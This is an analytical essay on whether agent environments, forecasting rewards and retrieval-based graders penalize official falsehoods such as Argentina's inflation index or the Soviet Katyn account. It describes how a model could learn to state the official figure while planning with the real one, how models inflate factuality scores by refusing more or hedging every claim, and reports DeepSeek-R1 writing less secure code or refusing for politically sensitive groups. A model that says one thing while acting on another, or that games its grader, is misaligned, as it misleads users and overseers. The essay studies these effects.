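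To make a budget based on 8% inflation work in a real shop, the government would have to hold down actual prices, not just publish a false index. But developers seldom train agents in real settings. Li and colleagues cite cost, safety risks, data privacy and the impossibility of repeating a real situation exactly. It also takes a year to see whether a budget for next year works.

A simulator returns results within seconds, but its designers decide what happens in it. A government agency could build a simulated Buenos Aires in which prices rise by 8% a year when they really rise by 20%. An agent that expects 8% inflation sets aside 108 pesos for goods that cost 100 pesos a year earlier, and can buy all of them. An agent that expects 20% sets aside 120 pesos and leaves 12 unspent. If the task also rewards other purchases, the second agent scores lower because its belief about the real city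 is accurate.

An environment can repeat a false official claim without any instruction from the state. Li and colleagues distinguish environments that run on written rules, such as program code, from those in which a neural network generates the agent's observations. A network that had learned about Argentina from official bulletins might well generate prices that agree with them. A rule-based environment would also repeat the official figures if its designers copied them into its database.

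A simulation can contradict the official account. A simulator that replayed the supermarket prices Cavallo collected would penalize a budget that assumed 8% inflation almost as much as a real shop would have. Whether an environment exposes a false claim depends on where its facts come from and whether the state could have written them.

Real environments can also reward an agent for using the official number, and sometimes using it is correct. If a rental contract ties payments to the official index, an agent calculating the rent has to use that index, even if it is inaccurate.

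### What agents train on today

The table combines the number of agent tasks of each type from two Chinese developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V3.2* and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes an earlier Xiaomi model. The last column is a judgment based on the task descriptions.

| Type of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiMo-V2-Flash | Could a state-endorsed claim decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
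| Searching the web | 50,275 (59%) | 150,000 (47%) | Sometimes, through what the documents say |
| Writing and repairing software | 24,667 (29%) | 120,000 (38%) | Almost never |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 (7%) | none listed | Rarely |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 (5%) | 50,000 (16%) | Occasionally, but the environment is simulated |

Search tasks outnumber software tasks in both reports, although Barber and Denain's interviewees described code and mathematics tasks as the most plentiful across the industry. Official claims are most likely to come up in search tasks, because the agent has to answer factual questions. But the agent succeeds only if its answer matches one that the developers' own agents found and checked online. If the web pages contain a false claim, the answer key may contain it too.

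Software tasks almost never test false official claims. A government's account of a massacre, for example, doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests or how it crashes. A typical task gives the agent a program with a reported fault and rewards the agent if the repaired program passes a set of tests. In the security tasks of MiMo-V2.6, the agent must produce an input that crashes a program, and software checks whether the crash has the required type and location.

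General tasks look more promising, because they involve prices, dates and budgets. In one example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the agent plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou and must keep restaurant and ticket costs under limits that depend on the hotel's price. This resembles the Buenos Aires budget, but the agent looks up every price in a database that another agent filled with data it had found online or generated. The grader checks the plan against the task's constraints, so a plan based on wrong stored prices could earn full marks and still leave a traveller without enough money.

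For office work, the newer MiMo-V2.6 uses local imitations of business software. Agents search the web to inform their plans, write the files and fill the databases, and a reviewing agent checks that names, numbers and dates agree. That check can catch a budget that contradicts an invoice, but not a false inflation rate used consistently. A MiMo model also scores the open-ended parts of the work, and it may share the false beliefs of the model in training. Barber and Denain describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg financial data terminal that use simulated data. If the copy of the terminal held only INDEC's figures, an agent asked for Argentine inflation would earn its reward by reporting them.

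*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one way real outcomes could enter training. DeepSeek collects failures from employees who use its models at work, then rebuilds each situation with imitation tools so that the model can practise on it. If an agent's budget had really fallen short in Buenos Aires, the company could turn that failure into a training task. Someone would first have to notice that the inflation figure caused the shortfall, and the rebuilt task would have to include the actual prices.

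### Political constraints can lower performance

If political constraints made a model worse at useful work, its developers would have a commercial reason to loosen them. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports some evidence that the constraints have this effect. CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail, such as whether the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. It tried each of 121 variations five times on every task, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model rated the code's security.

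When prompts included no added detail, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before some of these refusals, R1 had written a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals came from its weights.

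The size of the effect on security is uncertain. Each variation had 250 responses, so the gap of 8.2 percentage points for Tibet is between two and three standard errors if the responses were independent. With 121 variations, a few gaps of about that size could arise by chance, although chance is a less convincing explanation for a pattern across several related terms. The rating model's classification of code as vulnerable or not matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled responses. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such flaws.

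The cause is unknown too. CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have accidentally taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and so to write worse code for them, but says it lacks the information to confirm this. It found much the same pattern in a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censored answers from DeepSeek's smaller models of this kind, so a model can apparently write worse code for these groups without censoring its answers.

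None of the tasks depended on whether an official claim was true. A developer could train R1 to write secure code for a Tibetan bank without changing what it says about Tibetan history. The results show that political content can harm unrelated work, but training a model to avoid that harm would not favor a true account over a false one.

### Censored data and the censor's own systems

Censorship can also harm the state's own systems. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so a system trained on their public posts has few examples of the dissent it is supposed to recognise. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises.

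Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes an earlier stage of this research. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese social media company's model for scoring posts by political sensitivity. More censored data made almost no difference to accuracy, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that foreign data can only partly make up for what censored data lacks, because people inside China often discuss politics in a different language and style.

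Yang's research is closer to the problem of false claims than CrowdStrike's study, since the performance loss comes from the censored text itself. But the system is scored on recognising forbidden speech, whether or not that speech is true. A Soviet censor's program would have improved by learning that "the NKVD shot the prisoners" was forbidden, and it could have learned this without treating the sentence as true. Yang's research also concerns missing opinions more than repeated falsehoods.

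The remedy wouldn't correct the public account either. A government could train its censorship software on uncensored foreign posts, which would help it suppress the truth more accurately, and still keep those posts out of the training data for public chatbots.

### Planning with one figure and reciting another

An agent can learn the real inflation rate and still state the official one. Suppose real inflation is 20%, and a developer trains a model both on household budgets with real prices and on questions whose answer key contains the official 8%. The model loses a tenth of its reward on the budgets if it plans with 8%, and it loses the reward on the questions if it answers "20%". It gets the most reward by planning with 20% and answering "8%". Nothing in the training forces the two figures to agree, and the model can easily tell the tasks apart, because a purchase order looks nothing like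 a question about economic statistics.

The same split between what the model says and what it buys can appear even if no one rewards the official answer, because a reward based only on purchases doesn't depend on its statements about inflation. An agent could write the official rate into its budget, setting aside 108 pesos "at 8% inflation" and another 12 as a reserve, and the total would still buy the household's food. A grader would have to compare the stated rate with shop prices to correct the statement too.

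Published results don't establish how far such corrections spread. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* found that training on software tasks also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, but these gains don't show whether a model has stopped repeating official falsehoods. Neither CrowdStrike nor Yang compared a model's factual claims before and after agent training.

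A direct experiment could start from a model that repeats the 8% figure. Researchers would train one copy on budgets with Cavallo's recorded prices and another on the same budgets with prices that rise by 8%. They would then give both copies a new planning task and ask each how much Argentine prices had risen. If the copy trained on recorded prices planned accurately but still answered "8%", acting in the environment would have corrected the inflation rate it used for planning but not the one it stated.

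## Do rewards for forecasting penalize official falsehoods?

Rewards for forecasting can penalize an official falsehood if it leads to wrong predictions and the state doesn't determine which answers count as correct. A model that relies on Argentina's official inflation rate will predict next year's shop prices badly and receive less reward. But if developers score the predictions against the official index, the same method rewards the model for relying on it. Developers have used forecasting rewards to improve the predictions of several Chinese models, though nobody appears to have tested whether the models' political claims also changed.

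### How a model learns from forecasts

The method is reinforcement learning with later events as the answer key. Developers don't have to wait for those events, because a model's corpus ends on some date and the model has read nothing about what happened afterwards. Training goes through five steps:

1. Write questions about events after a cutoff date, each with a deadline and a resolution source, which is the publication or body whose word decides how the question came out.
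2. Give the model a question with news from before the cutoff, and hide everything later.
3. Let the model reason about the question several times and state a probability each time.
4. Look up the outcome and score each probability against it.
5. Adjust the weights so that the reasoning behind the better forecasts becomes more likely.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the fourth step. This model read news from after the cutoff and decided whether each event had happened, without seeing the forecasts.

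### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the model gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so developers use the negative of the score as the reward. A model that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

Let q be the event's real probability, given everything the forecaster knows. The score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so on average it is

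q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating the real probability. If q is 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.09 on average, a forecast of 1 scores 0.10, and a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.73, where lower scores are better. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

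*Future-as-Label* used another proper scoring rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The loss in next-token prediction has the same formula with the opposite sign. Pretraining scores the model against the next token in a document, while forecasting scores it against the outcome reported by the resolution source, which may or may not be independent of the official documents.

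### An inflation forecast with two answer keys

Suppose a question asks whether shop prices in Buenos Aires will rise by more than 15% over the next year. A model that trusts the official rate of 8% gives this a probability of 0.1. A model that has worked out that prices are rising by about 20% gives it 0.9. Prices then rise by 20%, while the official index reports 8%. The Brier scores depend on which figure settles the question:

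| Forecast | Shop prices decide | Official index decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (trusts the official rate) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 (expects the real rate) | 0.01 | 0.81 |

When forecasts are scored against shop prices, a model that trusts the official inflation rate loses 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that used the same rate to plan a household's food budget would lose only about a tenth of its reward. The forecast is also a single number, so a bad score is easier to trace to the inflation estimate than it would be after an agent's long series of purchases.

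Forecast scores can also correct a falsehood that the model accepts in every attempt. When all of a model's attempts at a math problem are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. But if four forecasts give a price rise probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, and the rise happens, their Brier scores are 0.90, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.72, where lower is better. All four are based on the official rate, but the forecast of 0.15 scored 0.09 better than average. Training therefore makes that forecast more likely, and the next group of forecasts will tend to be slightly higher. Over many such questions, the model could move a long way from the official figure even if it never started from the true one.

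The same arithmetic works in reverse when forecasts are scored against the official index. A model that began with an accurate view of prices would gradually learn to forecast low inflation.

### Experiments with forecasting rewards

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events with cryptocurrency. For each question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and showed the model headlines from before that date. In a further run, they added 100,000 software-generated questions. They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts for each. Its Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate,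 with a score of 0.151.

*Future-as-Label* used a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and 5,120 questions that software had written from news articles. On 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen. On 500 generated questions, the Brier score improved by 19%. All the authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary method generated the training questions, so they have an interest in the result. The model also started from a low baseline, scoring 0.247 on the Metaculus questions before training, barely better than answering 50% every time.

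Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster on questions whose answer is a name or place, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. They generated about 52,000 questions from 248,000 articles in five English-language outlets. Guessing rarely produces the right name, whereas it gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so training on those would often reward bad reasoning. On 302 test questions, the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters.

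In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained their model to look for evidence. The model, GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, searched a dated news archive, read articles and gave a probability for every possible outcome. It forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before the outcome was known, and received a score for each forecast. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, especially for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

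The table gives Brier scores before and after training. The scores for GLM-4.5-Air add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2 and are not comparable with the others:

| Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 |
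| GLM-4.5-Air | 230 events (Forecast-Dojo) | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 343 events (FutureX) | 0.612 | 0.528 |

Training can correct an official falsehood only if it changes how a model weighs what it reads. Ye and colleagues found some evidence of such a change. When they gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Without articles it scored only 0.035 better, so it had apparently learned to draw more from the evidence. Better searching added just 0.011 to 0.016. However, the experiment did not separate official sources from others, so the model may have learned to use all news better without giving official claims any less weight.

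### Leaks, extreme forecasts and lucky guesses

#### Leaked answers

A forecast tests a model only if the model can't look up the answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leak. Information from after the forecast date can appear in the material the model reads for the question, or the model can have already learned it in pretraining.

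The question itself often leaks the answer. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, although they had told the question-writing software to avoid this. When they trained a model on unfiltered questions, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

The other kind of leak is harder to exclude. *Future-as-Label* tested Qwen3-32B on forecasts dated from February 2025 and assumed that the model's corpus ended before the training events. But Chandak and colleagues note that Alibaba has published no end date for Qwen3's corpus, and they tested their own model only on events after Qwen3's release in April 2025. The untrained Qwen3-32B scored poorly, which suggests that it had memorized few of the answers, so a leak probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

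If information from after a question's date leaks into the material given to the model, it inflates the forecasting score and removes the need to learn to detect official falsehoods. Suppose a question from 2010 about Argentine prices comes with a 2013 article on the IMF's censure of Argentina. The model can forecast high inflation because the article reports that the official figures were wrong, without having to learn how to recognise the error from the evidence available in 2010.

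#### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

A proper scoring rule can stop rewarding honest probabilities when developers combine it with a common training method. DeepSeek's method for R1 divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When Turtel and colleagues used that method on forecasts without further safeguards, 39.3% of the model's probabilities were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. One forecast put the probability that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference at exactly zero.

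Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the reason with a simple artificial task. Questions fell into 20 categories, each with a fixed chance of a "yes", and the model could answer with any percentage from 1 to 99. With the division, the model learned to answer 99% in every category where "yes" was more likely than "no", and 1% in the rest. Without the division, it learned the true chances almost exactly. The same thing happened when they trained a Qwen model to predict the results of real gene experiments.

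Ye and colleagues derived the faulty method's target when there are many attempts. The method weights each outcome's real probability by 1/σ, where σ is the spread of the rewards that the model's forecasts would earn if that outcome occurred. Suppose the real chance of a price rise above 15% is 80%, and the forecasts cluster closely around 80%. If prices rise that much, the forecasts' Brier scores differ little, because (1 − p)² is fairly flat near p = 80%. If they don't, the scores differ about four times as much. Dividing by the spread therefore gives the rise four times the weight it should have relative to the other outcome. This changes the odds from 4:1 to 16:1 and moves the target from 80% to 94%. Once the forecasts cluster around 94%, the same calculation moves the target to more than 98%.

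This fault could remove a justified doubt about an official claim. Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that the government's inflation figure is badly wrong. A well-calibrated model would assign that probability, but the division would push it towards zero. A test of only the model's preferred answer would miss the change, since the model would prefer the official figure both before and after. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the division made the probabilities worse but left accuracy about the same. They omit the division, as do the developers of the other three forecasters in their final or best-performing versions.

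#### Bad reasoning and good luck

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a model can earn a high reward for an extreme forecast made without any evidence. A mathematical solution with unsound steps seldom reaches the right answer, but a baseless forecast of "yes" is right whenever the event happens. A model that expects high inflation in Argentina because of a numerological theory would get the same score of 0.01 as one that has compared shop receipts, so training would reinforce both arguments.

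A model that trusts the official figure can also get the better score by luck. If there is a 90% chance that prices will rise by more than 15%, this will happen in one case out of ten. This luck averages out over many questions, and developers could write plenty about prices, which change every month in thousands of shops. But a presidential election comes once every few years, and a single result may teach the model to trust the wrong source.

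Lee and colleagues also suggest asking related questions. A model that forecast 8% inflation could also be asked to forecast wage settlements, rents and the price of bread, so a false inflation rate would reduce its reward several times. They also suggest having another language model judge the reasoning. That judge would itself need to be free of the official falsehood, or it might mark down a sound argument because it ignored a government statistic.

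### Which official claims can a forecast test?

Forecasting rewards can penalize a false claim only if it implies something about what people will later observe. Argentina's inflation figures did so every month. The claim that Iraq had large weapons stockpiles also implied that inspectors would find them. A model that gave a 90% chance that inspectors would find stockpiles by the end of 2004 would have received a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Such a question needs a deadline, because without one officials can always say that the search isn't over, and the question never resolves against them.

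TradeSports, an online betting exchange, offered contracts on whether weapons of mass destruction would be found in Iraq. The markets predicted that they very likely would be, according to a passage by the economists Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*. In another passage, which appears in Midas Oracle's *Irak WMDs prediction markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz attribute this prediction to the dubious quality of the public information, which misled the markets as easily as it misled public opinion.

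The bettors had money at stake and still believed the official claim. A reward for accuracy gives a forecaster a reason to look for the truth, but it doesn't supply the evidence. A language model forecasting from the newspapers of early 2003 would probably have made the same mistake. The penalty would have come after the invasion and helped mainly with later claims of the same kind, which are rare.

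The Iraq episode also counts against one of Lee and colleagues' proposals. They recommend training models partly on market prices for events with few precedents, because the crowd's estimate is usually less noisy than a single outcome. In that case, this would have rewarded the model for agreeing with a crowd that the government had misled.

Katyn had almost no consequences that a forecaster could have checked. The closest was whether the Soviet government would admit in a given year that the NKVD shot the prisoners, and from 1944 to 1989 the answer was always no. A model that believed the Soviet account would have scored almost perfectly on that question, and so would a model that knew the truth and expected Moscow to keep lying. Their forecasts would have had reason to differ only in 1990, and only if the second model had noticed that Soviet policy was changing. The archives have since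 settled who was responsible, so nothing about the central claim is left to forecast.

Developers' quality checks remove questions about some of the official claims that a forecast could test. *Future-as-Label* discarded questions that its resolver could not settle with high confidence. From the questions generated for OpenForecaster, Chandak and colleagues kept only those with a definite, non-numeric answer. These rules are sensible for training a forecaster, but when a government bars inspectors or withholds data, questions about its claims become impossible to settle and are filtered out. The rule against numeric answers would also have excluded any question asking for Argentina's inflation rate.

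### Forecasting what officials will announce

One of the questions Chandak and colleagues generated asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, with an official announcement from parliament as its "Source of Truth". That source is right for this question because parliament's vote makes someone prime minister. An official inflation figure is different, because reporting that prices rose by 8% doesn't make it true.

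Many questions about public life mix an event with the official report of it. "Will inflation exceed 15%?" sounds like a question about prices, but whoever settles it will probably look up the official rate. A forecaster then does best by predicting the announcement, and knowing that the statistics are false helps. A model that understood Argentina well could give a 90% chance that shop prices would rise by more than 15% and a 10% chance that the official index would show it. If prices rose that much and the index didn't show it, the model's Brier score would be 0.01 on both questions.

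Scoring the model on both questions would therefore be more useful than choosing one. The difference between its two forecasts estimates how far the official figure is from the facts. This wouldn't teach the model to distrust every government. In Chile, Cavallo's online prices gave almost the same inflation rate as the statistics office, so the best forecasts for the two questions would also be almost the same.

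If every question in training used the official index, the model would earn its reward by predicting official bulletins, much as it did in pretraining.

The question's wording matters for the same reason. Rewarding a model for answering "Will inflation exceed 15%?" with "almost certainly not" trains it to make a false statement about prices. The same answer would be accurate if the question were "Will INDEC report inflation above 15%?"

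### Who decides the outcome?

Argentina's inflation-linked bonds are an example of a state controlling the resolution source. The government had borrowed in pesos through bonds whose principal rose with the official consumer price index, which it also controlled. From October 2007 to March 2011, a principal of 1,000 pesos would have grown to 1,350 pesos if it had followed the official index for supermarket goods, and to more than 2,000 if it had followed the prices Cavallo collected. These figures cover only supermarket goods, so bondholders' actual loss was different.

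An investor who wanted to forecast the payments on a bond tied to a false inflation index had to forecast the false index. A model trained to predict those payments would have had to do the same, even though the payments were real money. To reward the model for knowing the actual inflation rate, its developers would have had to ask it to predict what the payments would buy.

#### Venezuela's election

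Prediction markets have faced the same problem. After Venezuela's presidential election on 28 July 2024, the electoral council, which was aligned with President Nicolás Maduro, declared that he had won with about 51% of the vote to 44% for the opposition's Edmundo González, according to GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?*. Independent exit polls suggested that González had won by a wide margin. Argus Media reported that the opposition's review of voting data gave him 70%. CriptoNoticias noted that the council published no tally sheets to support its result.

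Polymarket had taken bets on the winner. Under its rules, official information from Venezuela was the main resolution source, but a consensus of credible reports would also be enough. CriptoNoticias reported that after the council's declaration, bettors gave Maduro an 85% chance. Polymarket eventually settled the market in favour of González.

A forecast of 85% for Maduro would therefore have scored 0.02 under a rule that followed the council and 0.72 under Polymarket's decision, although the votes were the same. The 85% price may not have been an estimate of who got more votes, since bettors make money by predicting how the market will settle.

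Turtel et al. and Ye et al. took their training questions from Polymarket, so their models learn from however Polymarket resolved each dispute. If a developer instead used a website that settles questions by what electoral councils announce, the model would learn to treat a council's announcement as the result.

#### Independent resolution sources

A forecasting question can be settled without relying on a single official body. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket's main rule for the 2024 American presidential election was to wait until the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all named the same winner. If they had disagreed, Polymarket would have settled the question by who took office. Under the main rule, no single government office could have decided the question, although the news organisations depend on vote counts that election officials release.

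Independence doesn't settle what a question means. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* describes a dispute over whether the United States had invaded Venezuela when it captured Maduro. Many bettors thought it had, but Polymarket said only an offensive meant to take control of territory would count. Both sides could agree on every event of the operation, so more evidence would not have helped. Training on such a question would teach the model Polymarket's definition of an invasion.

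Having a language model decide outcomes does not stop official falsehoods from affecting the rewards. The resolver in *Future-as-Label* reads news from after the event, and may accept an official falsehood if most of that news repeats it. *Future-as-Label* says that the resolver's mistakes only add noise because it never sees the forecasts, but this is true only of random mistakes. A resolver that regularly accepts one government's false figures will consistently penalize accurate forecasts about that country, and the forecasting model will learn to agree with the resolver.

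Larger training sets may make this more common. Lee and colleagues want developers to draw many more questions from public databases, including national economic statistics such as GDP, because a program can look up the answers. The provider is often the government whose performance the statistics measure. This will do little harm for most countries and most series, and it would have done little harm in Chile. In Argentina between 2007 and 2015, it would have produced thousands of questions with wrong answers.

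### Did the models' political claims change?

All four forecasters in these experiments began as Chinese open-weight models. Such models often repeat Chinese official positions or avoid contradicting them, so they would be good subjects for testing whether forecasting rewards penalize official falsehoods, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The four studies measured accuracy, calibration and, in one case, the consistency of long-term forecasts.

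The closest evidence comes from Chandak and colleagues. After training on forecasts, their model was also better calibrated on three tests of knowledge and reasoning that didn't involve forecasting, including SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. So training on forecasts can change how confidently a model answers questions about established facts. But a model can improve its calibration by becoming less confident wherever it often makes mistakes. It might lower its confidence that the Germans shot the prisoners from 99% to 70% and still give the Soviet answer.

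There are also reasons to expect little change. The questions came from English-language news and betting websites, and few of them would have depended on whether a Chinese official claim was true. The model that Turtel and colleagues started from is one of the smaller DeepSeek models in which Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship, so there was little to correct.

Researchers could test this easily by putting the same political questions, in Chinese and in English, to the models from before and after training, because both sets of weights are available for OpenForecaster and *Future-as-Label*. They would also need to rule out other effects of the training. For example, Turtel and colleagues took away reward when their model wrote passages in Chinese, and language models tend to describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. A model that had only learned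 to reason in English might therefore give less favourable answers. To separate this effect from that of learning from outcomes, researchers could train a third copy on the same questions with the outcomes shuffled at random. That copy would get the same practice in English but learn nothing from events.

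## Does checking claims against retrieved documents penalize them?

Checking a model's claims against retrieved documents penalizes a false official claim if the documents contradict it and rewards the claim if they repeat it. Retrieval means looking up documents, usually with a search engine, and using them to answer a question or grade an answer. A grader that uses retrieval scores factual statements directly, unlike next-token prediction, mathematics problems, budgets and forecasts, so it can check answers to settled questions such as who shot the prisoners at Katyn. But it measures agreement with documents rather than with events, and a government can write or remove the documents.

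### Two uses of retrieval

When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, software adds the pages it finds to the text the model reads, but the model's weights stay the same. If a user asks who shot the Polish prisoners and the search finds the Politburo's 1940 order, the model may answer "the NKVD", but it may go back to "the Germans" the next time someone asks without a search.

Retrieval used for grading happens during training. The model typically answers from memory, and a second model compares its answer with retrieved documents. The result becomes a reward that changes the weights, so the effect remains when no documents are available.

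### How the grader works

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a grader based on VeriScore, an existing method for measuring factual accuracy. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims that someone could check.
2. Software runs a Google search for evidence on each claim.
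3. A language model reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into one reward for the whole answer.

The formula is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW.

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. The first term is therefore roughly the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if another model judges the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. In the main version, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1.

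*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A grader compares the whole answer with up to eight retrieved passages and gives 0 if any part of the answer contradicts them and 1 otherwise.

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) graded the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. One part of the reward is the share of factual claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports. Another part gives 2 points for a correct final answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

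### Grading Katyn with two sets of documents

Suppose a model writes that the Katyn Forest is near Smolensk, that the victims were Polish prisoners, that they died in autumn 1941 and that the Germans shot them. A second answer keeps the first two claims but gives the date as spring 1940 and says the NKVD shot them. One developer grades both answers against a Soviet encyclopedia that follows the 1944 commission. Another grades them against an open archive that contains the Politburo's order and Shelepin's note.

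The table shows the reward for each answer, along with two evasive ones. "Support" is the first term of the formula, F/(T + 1), and "no contradiction" is the all-or-nothing reward:

| Answer | Support, encyclopedia | Support, archive | No contradiction, encyclopedia | No contradiction, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Germans, autumn 1941 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| The NKVD, spring 1940 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
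| "A Soviet commission blamed the Germans and gave the date as autumn 1941" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The developers follow the same steps with either source, but checking answers against the encyclopedia penalizes the true answer, while checking them against the archive penalizes the false one. The penalty can be large. If 15 of 16 attempts blame the Germans and one blames the NKVD, the all-or-nothing reward with DeepSeek's formula gives the true answer an advantage of −3.87 when the encyclopedia is used and +3.87 when the archive is used.

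The third answer does well with both graders because it reports what the commission claimed, and that report is accurate whoever fired the shots. The model could learn to attribute every disputed claim and never say whether it is true. The grader also has to keep the attribution when it splits up the answer. If it shortened this one to "the Germans shot the prisoners", a check against the archive would penalize an accurate sentence.

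A grader can also fail when the documents contain no relevant evidence. If they never mention who shot the prisoners, the support score treats both the true and the false answer as unsupported, while the all-or-nothing reward accepts both, so neither method trains the model to favor the true answer.

### Fewer errors, but few new correct answers

All three methods reduced the rate of errors that their graders or answer keys could detect:

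| Study and model | What the percentages measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported claims in long answers | 55.0% | 31.9% |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B | Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| *KnowRL*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Wrong short answers (SimpleQA) | 78.0% | 57.7% |

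Much of the improvement came from models refusing more questions and making fewer claims. In the *KnowRL* experiment, refusals on SimpleQA rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and wrong answers fell by almost exactly the same amount. The share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

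*Learning to Reason for Factuality* is a partial exception, since the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The researchers used versions of VeriScore for both training and testing, and no people checked the results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to make claims that VeriScore counts as supported.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also told Qwen3-8B to give its best guess on every question. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The model had learned when to say "I don't know" but had barely changed its guesses. If the same happened with Katyn, a model could stop blaming the Germans in ordinary conversation and still blame them when a user insisted on an answer.

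#### What a refusal earns

Whether a model answers or refuses depends on the reward for refusing. Under the all-or-nothing reward, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer, so guessing never has a higher expected reward than refusing. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps it from refusing everything. Under *KnowRL*'s points for final answers, guessing has the higher expected reward if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so the chance only has to be above 10%.

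Suppose 95% of a model's answers blame the Germans, 4% are "I don't know" and 1% name the NKVD. With the open archive and the all-or-nothing reward, the last two answers both score 1. But the model answers "I don't know" four times as often as it names the NKVD, so training initially reinforces that answer four times as strongly. The false answer becomes rarer, mostly because the model answers "I don't know" instead.

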